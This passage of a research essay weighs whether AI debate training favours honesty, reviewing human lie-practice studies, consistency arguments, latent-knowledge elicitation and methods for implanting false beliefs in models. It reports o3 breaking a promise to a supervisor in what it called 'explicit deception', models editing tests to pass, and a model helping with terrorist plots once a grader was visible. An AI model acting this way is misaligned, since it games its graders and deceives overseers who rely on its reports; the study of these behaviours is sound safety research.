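| Lies during training | Training set: before → after | Other set: before → during → after |
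|---|---|---|
| 75% | 111 → 24 | 222 → 53 → 180 |
| 50% | 226 → 131 | 148 → 145 → 171 |
| 25% | 189 → 269 | 163 → 239 → 127 |

While people were lying often, lying became easier even on the other set of questions. Once they went back to lying half the time, it stayed easier only on the questions they had repeatedly lied about.

Even that result is less certain than it looks. On the training set, the gap fell by 87 milliseconds in the group that lied most and by 95 in the group that lied half the time. The clearest difference was between people who had mostly lied and people who had mostly told the truth. Each group had only 14 people, so the experiment could give only an imprecise measure of the benefit of practising a lie.

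Some of the benefit during training may also have come from switching less often. People are slower when they change tasks, and someone who lies most of the time rarely switches between truth and lies. Van Bockstaele, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015), in *When deception becomes easy*, removed this difference by making everyone alternate between lies and true answers on the questions they measured. Among 121 people, frequent lying still reduced the extra errors from lying, to 1.5 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for people who mostly told the truth. But it no longer reduced the extra time lies took, which was 88 milliseconds in the group that lied most and 57 in the group that lied least, a difference that could easily be chance.

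A second experiment, with 68 people, suggested that frequent lying also gets easier because people keep the goal of lying in mind. On half the questions, a cue told them in advance whether to lie or tell the truth, and the proportion of lies mattered less on those questions.

Older experiments, in which people practised both lying and telling the truth, found less benefit from practice. In *Practice Effects, Workload, and Reaction Time in Deception* (2005), Vendemia, Buzan and Green had people lie and tell the truth equally often over three sessions, and the extra time for lying stayed constant. In *Differential effects of practice on the executive processes* (2005), Johnson, Barnhardt and Zhu had people lie about which words they had memorized. According to Hu and colleagues, practice made those lies faster, but they were still slower than true answers.

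Brain recordings from the same experiment suggested the opposite of what the training studies found. *Inhibition and cognitive workload during deception about planned behavior* reports that, in those recordings, practice reduced signs of mental effort for true answers but not for lies. In the paper's own experiment, people lied about what they planned to do, and repetition did not reduce those signs at all.

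Weak evidence suggests that practice at one component of lying can transfer between tasks. In *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects* (Mazzuca, Benassi and colleagues, 2021), one group practised pressing the key on the opposite side from a shape on the screen, which requires overriding an automatic response but not lying. The extra time the group took to lie then fell from 584 milliseconds to 392. But it also fell from 539 to 418 in a group that did no training, so most of the improvement may have come from taking the test twice.

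Practice can make a particular lie almost as fast to tell as the truth, but there is little evidence that it makes people faster at inventing new lies. Uneven practice explains some of the difference between the experiments' results. Hu and colleagues gave people 360 extra trials of lying and none of telling the truth, while in the experiments with equal practice, lying mostly remained slower.

### How far the human evidence applies to models

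The difference between repeated lies and new ones probably applies to models too. A model that has often given the same false answer can store it like any other fact, but a new lie may still require it to retrieve the truth, suppress it and produce a substitute. Human response times do not carry over to models, because they include reading a question, changing tasks and pressing a key, none of which has an obvious equivalent in reasoning tokens.

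Models can also practise far more than people. In the 2012 experiment by Van Bockstaele and colleagues, people saw each training question only about six times. Longer training might change much older habits. Hu and colleagues point to an experiment on a version of the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring what the word says. Two or four hours of practice did not reverse the usual interference from an old habit, but 20 hours did. So although short practice did not transfer in people, this does not show that training would fail to transfer in models.

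Another difference is how easily the speaker can find the truth. People in these experiments answered questions about their own names or what they had drunk that day, which they could recall almost immediately. In a difficult debate, working out the truth may be the hardest part of honest play. Van Bockstaele and colleagues describe a theory by McCornack and colleagues in which lying is harder than honesty when the truth is easy to recall, but can be easier when it is not. A liar who needs the exact truth would still have to work it out, but a debater who is indifferent to the truth would not. Researchers have measured growing indifference to the truth in models trained on people's approval.

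The participants also did not have to persuade a judge. A computer signaled when to lie, and the false answer was usually the opposite of the true one. A model trained through debate could learn which lies persuade a judge as well as how to produce them quickly.

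## The argument that truth is easier to learn because it is consistent

Practice made people faster at telling lies they repeated, but apparently not new ones, possibly because a truthful person can answer new questions from the same knowledge as old ones, while a liar has to invent something that fits. In Carlsmith's example, two people are asked what they were doing on the night of a murder. The innocent person only has to remember, but the murderer has to make up details and keep them consistent, a job that honest people can "offload onto the world itself".

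Applied to training, this becomes an argument that honest play should gain more from amortization than dishonest play:

1. True answers all follow from one picture of the world.
2. A false answer needs either an exception to that picture or a second picture.
3. Training favours knowledge that takes little space to store.
4. Knowledge that takes little space is cheap to use, so training reduces the run-time cost of honest answers more than that of dishonest ones.

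Carlsmith's own conclusion is more cautious. People often deceive each other successfully, and a deceiver who is much more sophisticated than the audience may find it easy, like an adult playing a bluffing game against children. Carlsmith expects the extra work of deception to matter most when thinking time is scarce, as it is under a speed penalty.

### Ten towns on a straight road

Suppose ten towns lie on a straight road, at 0, 3, 7, 12, 20, 26, 35, 41, 50 and 58 kilometres from its start. There are 45 distances between pairs of towns, but a model that stores the ten positions can compute each distance by subtraction. If each number takes 6 bits, enough for whole numbers up to 63, the positions take 60 bits and a full list of distances takes 270.

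The towns at 12 and 20 are 8 kilometres apart. Suppose the model lies and gives the distance as 10. For any three towns on a straight road, the longest distance must equal the sum of the other two. The town at 0 is 12 kilometres from the first town and 20 from the second, but 12 plus the false 10 is 22. The same check fails with each of the other seven towns, so the lie makes eight triples inconsistent. Storing the true positions takes 60 bits. The lie adds 6 bits to record which pair is the exception and 6 for the false distance, bringing the total to 72.

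Suppose the model gives the position of the town at 12 as 14. This changes nine distances, but all 120 possible triples still add up, because the false distances also come from a single set of positions. The false map takes 60 bits, as many as the true one. A liar that needs both maps can store the true one and add which town has moved (4 bits) and where to (6 bits). That makes 70 bits, so storing nine false distances that fit together takes less space than storing one that doesn't fit with the rest.

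A judge who only compares the model's answers with each other will eventually catch the isolated lie but will never catch the moved town. Exposing the moved town requires measuring actual distances. Measuring one of the 45 distances at random has a one-in-five chance of finding one that the moved town makes false, and five different measurements have a 69% chance. Five measurements would catch the isolated lie only 11% of the time.

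Honest answers follow from one picture of the world, but dishonest answers can too. The consistency argument works against isolated lies but is much weaker against a coherent falsehood, which is a set of false statements that follow one rule and do not contradict each other.

Coherent falsehoods are harder to construct in the real world than this example suggests. A real town appears in bus timetables and on other people's maps, so a liar who gives it a false location may have to change those too. The more the judge already knows about a subject, the more a false account of it has to cover. But debate is meant for questions the judge knows little about, where the liar may not have to change much.

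### How cross-examination makes inconsistency costly

Debate can force a liar to be consistent, which should take more work than just sounding right. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes why they needed a rule to enforce consistency. In 2019 they had people debate physics problems, and the dishonest debaters often won by making ambiguous claims. A claim would have two meanings, one true and one that supported the false conclusion, and the debater would defend whichever was being challenged less at the time.

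Their remedy was cross-examination. When a debater makes a claim, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which knows nothing about the debate after that point, and show its answers to the judge. People cannot be copied, so in one version for human debaters each side had two members, and one waited outside the room to play the copy.

One of their examples is a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The right answer is eight, and the dishonest debater says nine. The argument narrows to the numbers up to 10, where the dishonest debater claims five primes instead of four, including two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the two are 5 and 7, but 5 is counted twice because it is also one of the primes up to 5. If "between" excludes 5, the only prime is 7. The honest debater asks a copy which meaning was intended, and either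 answer reveals a false step that the judge can check.

The dishonest debater therefore has to commit to the details in advance or risk giving different answers. The rules let the questioner put the same question to copies several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge any of the answers. If a copy chooses between two answers each time, and gives its usual one with probability p, the chance that ten copies contradict each other at least once is

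1 − p¹⁰ − (1 − p)¹⁰

A liar who improvises and gives the usual answer 80% of the time would be caught 89% of the time. Raising that consistency to 99% would cut the chance of being caught to about 10%. Training could do this by storing the false details in a debater's weights, so that every copy gives the same answer without having to work it out.

In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems on which honest play wins from PSPACE, the problems a computer could solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, to NEXP, where even a proof of the right answer may be exponentially long. But the PSPACE and NEXP results both assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have realistic limits, judges can trust only what the debaters have enough computation to verify, which corresponds to a much smaller class called MA.

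Cross-examination also has weaknesses that more computing power would not fix. A debater who has given a town a false position on the map can repeat that position every time. The honest debater can then identify the disputed claim, but still needs evidence about the town that the judge will accept. In the prime-number debate, the judge could check the claim by counting. Barnes and colleagues also expected that a debater might succeed by evading questions and never committing to an answer, although a debater who refuses to endorse a claim should not be able to rely on it later. Cross-examination also does not help against an obfuscated argument, because the honest debater does not know which step to ask about.

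### What models learn from contradictory answers

If training favours compact knowledge, a model trained on both right and wrong answers to the same questions should assign higher probability to the right ones, even when both are equally common. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small language models from scratch on mathematics. A revised version of the paper adds stricter controls and withdraws several earlier claims.

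The main training set had 5,000 problems, and each appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, so a step might end in 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, every error of a given type followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. The false rule is about as compact as the true one, while random errors have no short description.

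Krestnikov measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution, compared with all the wrong solutions that the error-making program could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)]

Measured by the total probability it gives the correct solution, a model that simply reproduced how often it had seen right and wrong solutions would score exactly 50%. The more usual test compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, which can be very misleading. Suppose a model gives 50% of its probability to the correct solution and 5% to each of ten wrong ones. Right and wrong answers are equally likely overall, but the correct solution is ten times as likely as any single wrong one. In Krestnikov's largest model in the main experiment, the correct solution was the more likely one in 87.4% of such pairs but had only 59.0% of the total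 probability.

The table shows the correct solution's share, in percent, for four sizes of model.

| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | One false rule, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

The 86-million-parameter model preferred correct solutions to ones with random errors, but no model of any size preferred correct solutions to ones that followed the false rule. The scores slightly below 50% are mostly due to the false solutions being a little shorter, since models assign higher probability to shorter texts.

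Small models spread some probability over wrong solutions that never appeared in training, so their very low scores against random errors do not mean that they preferred errors. In a related test with no errors in the training data, the smallest model still gave the correct solution a probability of only 64.1%, while the largest gave it 99.7%.

A second set of mathematics problems gave similar results at 86 million parameters, 59.4% against random errors and 50.1% against a false rule. Krestnikov also tried ordinary text from Wikipedia, replacing names consistently so that every "France" became "Japan". Models did not favour the true version there either, preferring the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs. When a false rule was more common than the true one, the models followed the majority. The smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were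 false, and in 90% when 80% were false.

### Predictable errors and the limits of the experiments

Krestnikov originally argued that a model's preference for truth grows with the length of the description a false system needs. To test this, Krestnikov used false rules that added a number from a table to the first multiplication in each problem. The table had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries, and a longer table meant a longer rule. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively. The share didn't rise with the length of the rule, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

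The first of those numbers is also the one exception to the finding about coherent rules. Adding the same number every time is as simple as a false rule can be, but models of every size still preferred the correct solution, with a share between 55.6% and 63.0%. Krestnikov has no measured explanation. The rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, so perhaps the models had to learn it as an exception to arithmetic instead of a replacement for it. This is only a guess, but it would fit the consistency argument.

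Another experiment suggests that predictability matters more than length. Krestnikov kept the same set of about 17.5 possible wrong solutions per problem and changed only the method of choosing among them for the training data. In some versions, the choice depended on the last digit of one or more numbers in the problem, a pattern that a model could in principle learn. The table shows the results for a model with 474 million parameters.

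| What decided the wrong solution | Correct solution's share |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| All the numbers together, a pattern the model did not learn | 54.8% |
| The last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| The last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| The last digit of one number | 43.4% |

The correct solution lost its advantage when the model could learn which error to expect. The same difference between the easiest pattern and pure chance appeared in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

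However, a share below 50% does not show that the model had come to prefer the false system. The correct solution still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong solution that the pattern picked out. The rest of the lost probability went to other wrong solutions, possibly because the model had become less sure of its arithmetic. The versions also used different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at arithmetic to begin with.

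These models are very small by current standards, and the larger ones trained on less than half of their data. Of the four sizes in the main experiment, only the models with 86 million parameters preferred truth to random errors on both sets of problems, although those with 12 million or more did so on the second set. Nearly all the evidence comes from formal mathematics, where a false rule has little else to contradict. A much larger model trained on text about the wider world might be better at detecting that a false rule does not fit the rest of its data.

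Even so, the results are fairly strong evidence against the idea that training favours truth as such. Training disfavoured errors the model could not predict. A debater's lies could easily be predictable, for example if they all follow from one false claim.

### How easily a model can learn a second picture

Krestnikov's models learned true and false answers together, while a dishonest debater would usually know the truth first. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model that already has a true belief can be trained to adopt a false one. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The documents included articles and textbook passages that described the claim's background and consequences.

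The model then used the false temperature when it wrote software for an oven, and the claim also affected its estimates of quantities several steps removed from it. It usually kept to such claims through four rounds of debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference. By contrast, editing single facts directly in the model's weights often taught it one consequence of the false claim but not the others.

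The method's limits partly support the consistency argument. False claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, were much less stable. The model would use the false law to solve physics problems, then correctly identify it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. False claims seem to be easiest to learn when they don't conflict with the model's other knowledge.

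A model that repeats a false claim it has come to believe is mistaken, not dishonest. So these experiments show that a model can store a coherent falsehood and use it fluently, but not that it can do so while knowing it is false. They also required a new round of training for each claim, and a debater who needs a different lie for every question could not rely on that.

Later work partly removed that last obstacle. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model on documents about thousands of different false facts, with the relevant fact for each document stated in a special section of the prompt. They then put new false facts in that section and counted how often the model acted on a fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original model, Qwen3-8B, did this 9% of the time. The rate rose to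 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

This is a fairly direct case of amortizing a false picture, since the model learned once how to adopt false facts and could then adopt new ones from a sentence. It also kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, which training on a single false fact tended to damage. The researchers looked inside the model for signs of words like "false" or "wrong" and found no more of them for these false facts than for true ones.

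The adopted facts were weaker than those learned in the usual way, especially when a user pushed back twice, as an opponent in a debate would. The new facts also came from the same program as the training facts, which probably made them easier. Someone else supplied each false fact, so the experiment did not test the debater's task of choosing one that wins. Still, the result makes it hard to maintain that every new falsehood must be worked out slowly from scratch.

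### Whether consistency identifies what a model knows

If truth were the only consistent picture inside a model, researchers could find what the model knows by searching for consistency. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed such a search. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and recorded the model's internal activity for each. They then trained a simple probe, a small formula that reads this activity, to assign each statement a probability of being true. The probe never saw the correct answers. It only had to minimize

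[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is zero when the probe assigns one of the statements a probability of 0, and it stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When the prompt included wrongly answered questions meant to mislead the model, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not fall. At the time, this was a promising sign that consistency could separate the knowledge stored in a model from the answers it gives.

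Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the formula does not single out truth. A probe can get a perfect score using any feature h that is either 1 or 0 for each question, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. If the probe sets p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h, both terms are zero, even if h is unrelated to the answer. In practice, which feature the probe finds depends on which ones are easiest to find.

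Their experiments showed the same thing. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and tested whether a probe could tell if each review was positive. The probe's accuracy fell to 50%, and in many runs it learned to detect the added word perfectly. When they instead added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe learned to detect Alice's opinion.

More demanding consistency checks would rule out the banana feature, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that they would rule out Alice's opinion. To predict text, a language model has to represent what many different people believe, and those beliefs can be consistent too. In the road example, more checks would rule out the isolated lie but never the map with the moved town. The same problem arises with a model's prediction of what its judge will believe.

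Later methods have had similar trouble. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for logically consistent answers that help predict one another. To test its limits, the researchers pretended to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than chance at detecting this preference. The failure is understandable because nothing in the model linked the sun to good poetry, but it shows that the method can only find ideas that are already prominent in the model.

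Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods and found that truth often does not stand out enough for them to find it. When they added a note that someone agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Nearly every method sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, even when prompted to judge whether they were true. The methods' confidence was also about as high on political opinions, which have no factual answer, as on mathematics. Combining several methods helped only partly.

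Models may still have a representation of truth, and *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains why training might produce one. False statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both reported as not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one false statement can therefore predict the next one better.

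They tested this with small models trained on pairs of facts that were either both true or both false. The models first memorized the true facts, within about 1,000 training steps, and only after about 7,500 did they begin to separate true statements from false ones. In the researchers' simplified theory, the most a model can gain from this per prediction is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

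where ρ is the proportion of true examples. This is a full bit when half the examples are true but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The models still learned the distinction at 99%, although it took them longer than when errors were more common.

Learning to recognize falsehood does not make a model more honest, though. In Llama-3-8B, putting two false sentences before a question instead of two true ones made the correct answer about 4.6 times less likely. The model used its internal truth signal to predict that more false statements would follow. The small models were trained on random false facts, so they could only become less certain after a false statement. If the falsehoods were coherent, a model might use the same signal to choose which of two complete accounts to answer from, which would make switching between them easy. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test that case.

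### Why compact knowledge can still be slow to use

The last step of the consistency argument, which infers that compactly stored knowledge takes little computation to use, is the weakest. Compact knowledge often takes more computation to use. The ten positions on the road take less than a quarter of the space of the 45 distances, but a model that stores positions has to look up two numbers and subtract, while one that stores distances can look up the answer directly. Chess is a more extreme case. The rules fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but finding that move can take an enormous amount of computation.

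So honest answers can all follow from one consistent account of the world and still be hard to work out, as they were for the models that knew every individual fact but could not combine two of them. Models can memorize the results of the most common combinations during training, but a hard debate is likely to depend on an uncommon one. A liar who works from a coherent false account has the same difficulty deriving answers, so the consistency argument gives honesty an advantage here only if the false account is larger or harder to use than the true one.

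Any advantage also has to be large enough to affect the outcome of training. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning that deception requires probably counts against it, but that other influences, such as how early developers stop training, could easily outweigh a difference this small. A strict speed penalty would make the difference matter more.

The argument also compares honesty only with lying. A debater that is indifferent to the truth needs only a good model of the judge, not a second model of the world. The model of the judge can be just as consistent as a model of the world and may be much smaller.

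## Learning what the judge will believe instead of what is true

A model that predicts what the judge will believe or reward is probably the strongest alternative to the truth as something compact to learn. Every verdict in training is another example to learn it from.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined whether training could favour telling the truth over predicting what a judge will believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, their report for the Alignment Research Center, an alignment theory group, examines how to get a model to report facts that it uses in its calculations but that people cannot see.

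### The guarded diamond

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. The actions are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge only the footage. In some sequences, a thief tampers with the camera and takes the diamond while the footage still shows it in place. To predict that footage correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere.

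Christiano and colleagues suppose that developers add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on easy cases, where they can see what happened. Two very different reporters would answer every question about these cases correctly.

The direct translator finds the variables that represent the diamond in the predictor's calculations and puts them into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person would conclude from them. When a thief fools the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

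The translator is therefore honest, while the simulator's answers do not depend on whether they are true. If someone removed the diamond from the vault without changing the footage, the translator's answer would change but the simulator's would not.

When people's answers are right, training on them cannot separate the simulator, which predicts what a person would say, from the translator, which reports what the model knows. When the answers are wrong, training favours the simulator, because it repeats the mistake while the translator loses reward for contradicting it. Better answers help only up to a point. Suppose the camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of. One person exploits the ninth and labels the footage as tampered with, while an observer thinks of three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer would fail this test, but one that checks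 all 100 weaknesses would pass. That second reporter could still rely only on human knowledge, and would then miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

The judge could learn more through debate, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would be enough even if debate worked as intended. Training a network on data may uncover some knowledge with much less computation than any process of explanation that people can follow. With the same computing budget, the predictor could then learn things that no debate had explained.

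### Penalties meant to favour the translator

If the two reporters give the same answers in training, developers could still try to favour the translator by penalizing some feature of how the simulator works. To test such penalties, Christiano and colleagues treated both the predictor's and the person's picture of the world as a Bayesian network, a set of variables with probabilities that describe how each depends on others. For each penalty, they then looked for a case in which it would fail.

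"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first considers penalizing the reporter's complexity, meaning the amount of information needed to describe it. A human simulator must contain a model of how people understand the world, while a translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The translator should therefore be simpler, but this may not hold for a very large predictor. If the predictor represents a room as physical fields, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules and solid objects, before it can count the people in the room. The simulator's description stays the same length however large the predictor grows, so it could eventually be shorter than the translator's.

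A speed penalty penalizes the reporter for the computation it uses. To answer even one question, the simulator has to work out how a person would understand the events, while the translator might only have to look up the answer. The translator can also reuse the predictor's work, which could save more computation as the predictor grows. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, the translator might have to read a great many of them to answer almost any question, and simulation may be fairly easy on the training questions. Very hard problems, such as reading an encrypted message, might not give the translator an advantage either, because both reporters could fail at them. Christiano and colleagues considered this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones, because a clever choice of training questions might still make simulation slower than translation.

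Developers could also penalize a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. A simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the camera will later reveal the theft, for example because a fake screen rips. This penalty fails when a careful thief tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. At that point, the predictor has not yet computed whether the thief will take the diamond, but it can already compute that people will believe the diamond is safe. So a judge model can sometimes reach an answer before the truth is available.

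Another proposal is to penalize reporters that work with many predictors, since a translator depends on the details of one predictor, while a simulator would work with any predictor that represents footage the same way. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by detecting the predictor it was trained with and outputting nonsense for any other. This check takes little space if the predictor is simple to describe, as a model of many atoms obeying a few physical laws would be.

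Finally, developers could compare answers across situations. If two situations have nearly the same footage but only one shows obvious tampering, a simulator might report tampering only in that one. If such inconsistencies were penalized, the simulator would have to compute answers that people would find consistent across many cases, and Christiano and colleagues thought that honest answers might then take less computation. They also suspected that some false set of answers would always pass, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. The difficulty of finding such a set depends mostly on how people think, so it might not increase as the predictor grows.

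These counterexamples show that the penalties can fail, but not how often they would. Christiano and colleagues rejected any method that failed in even one plausible case, and they did not train any reporters. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that some method would work in every case.

### A race between translation and simulation

A speed penalty could therefore select the human simulator, even though it is meant here to select the translator. Suppose, using invented numbers, that simulating the judge takes 200 units of computation on any question, while translation takes 10 units for each internal variable the translator reads. It reads one variable when the model's concepts match human ones, and each step away from human concepts triples that number.

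| Steps away from human concepts | Cost of translation | Cost of simulating the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 200 |
| 1 | 30 | 200 |
| 2 | 90 | 200 |
| 3 | 270 | 200 |
| 4 | 810 | 200 |

Translation takes less computation up to two steps and more from three steps on. At four steps it takes 610 more units. With a penalty of 0.001 points per unit, the translator would have to win 61 percentage points more often to earn as much reward.

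If training cuts the computation for both simulation and translation tenfold, simulation still starts to need less than translation at three steps, but at four steps the translator needs to win only 6.1 percentage points more often. If training cuts only the computation for simulation, to 20 units, simulation already needs less at one step. The second case is plausible when the same judge, or the same kind of judge, decides every case. Predicting the judge is then a recurring task with feedback from every verdict, and a model can do it well without being right every time. The distilled model that learned to pick people's preferred replies in four tokens had a similar task. Translation also recurs, but verdicts reward it only where the judge can recognize the truth.

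The result would reverse if the model's concepts stayed close to human ones. They may do so for many everyday subjects, since language models learn largely from human writing. The result would also reverse if the predictor had already computed the needed fact in a form the translator could read directly, because translation would then take about 10 units however large the predictor was.

Making the judge harder to simulate would help too. If the judge has several cameras and can send someone into the vault, the verdict depends on where the diamond really is, so a simulator has to work that out as well. In a debate, the simulator also has to predict what the opponent will reveal. Knowing that the camera image is false won't help the opponent, though, if nothing it can say would convince the judge.

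### Evidence that training makes models follow the judge

During reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, real models have already become more sensitive to what their judge rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The judge was an automatic grader, and the paper defined reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

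A model that pleases its grader and one that does what its developers want behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained copies of each version on invented documents that set the two against each other. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain style of code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred the alternative. Another copy learned the reverse. For each style, the researchers then calculated

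gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when the other party prefers it

A positive gap means the model followed the grader's preference over the other party's. The experiment included the second party because a model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as its users' preference too. The documents described what each party preferred but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model could not just copy the behaviour.

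The researchers used neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks, in which the grader's preference conflicted with what users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law called for. On average across 14 coding evaluations, o3 increasingly favoured the grader over each of the other three during training. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little. The shift towards the grader was clear on short programming tasks but mixed on two of the four evaluations they examined most closely.

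They also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its work only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

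In each case, the model believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. In one response, the late version recalled that leadership treated broken commitments as failures, but reasoned that the grader would check only whether the code passed its tests, and broke the promise. It described this in its reasoning as "explicit deception". The results were similar in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports.

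Models that had learned to cheat on tests changed in the same direction. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than this one way of cheating.

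These experiments measured how strongly beliefs about the grader affected behaviour, but not how much computation those beliefs saved. There are some signs that a model can use its beliefs about the grader without writing about them. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of responses but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 reasoned about graders internally without putting this into words, and did so more as training went on. The model's internal representation of the grader was evidently useful, since suppressing it lowered the model's reward in training.

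The o3 results come from a single training run, and the one replication attempt so far found no such effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, so this does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make a model more reward-seeking.

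### Why varied training could favour a judge model

Training on many different tasks may make a judge model more useful, but *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied training also makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it starts out rare.

Another invented example shows why. Suppose a habit suited to one task starts out 100 times as common as reward-seeking, both earn the same reward, and each round of training doubles the relative frequency of whatever earned it. After 12 rounds on that one task, both have doubled 12 times, so the habit is still 100 times as common. If the 12 rounds instead cover 12 different tasks, each task's habit doubles only once, from 100 to 200. Reward-seeking works in every task, so it doubles 12 times, from 1 to 4,096, and ends up about 20 times as common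 as any one habit.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduced a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that training selects traits by their connection with reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked features inside a model during 20 steps of training on school mathematics. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became stronger or weaker. The experiment used only one kind of task, so it did not test the effect of training on varied tasks.

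Variety in the tasks also helps honesty, because reporting what one's information supports is a general strategy too. If the graders were right on all 12 tasks, honest reporting would also double 12 times. If they rewarded false answers on two of them, honest reporting would double only ten times, and reward-seeking would gain on it by a factor of four. Variety works against narrow tricks, but whether it favours honesty or reward-seeking depends on how often the graders are wrong and which strategy is more common to begin with.

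### Whether seeking reward is dishonest when the judge is well informed

A reward-seeking model can behave honestly if its judge is well informed. Suppose the judge in the passport example checks the office's current processing times before every verdict. To predict the verdict, the model has to find out how long a passport takes. If its information changes from two weeks to six, its answer changes too, so by the definition used here it is playing honestly with this judge. Modeling the judge also no longer saves computation, because the model has to find the truth to predict the verdict.

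This honesty depends on the judge, though. Changing the model's beliefs about the judge could change its answer, even if its information about passports stayed the same, whereas a translator would give the same answer whoever was judging. The late version of o3 broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but it had not become generally reliable.

The presence of a grader can affect a model's behavior as much as the grader's preferences do. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model still refused to help ordinary users with terrorist plots, but the researchers could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

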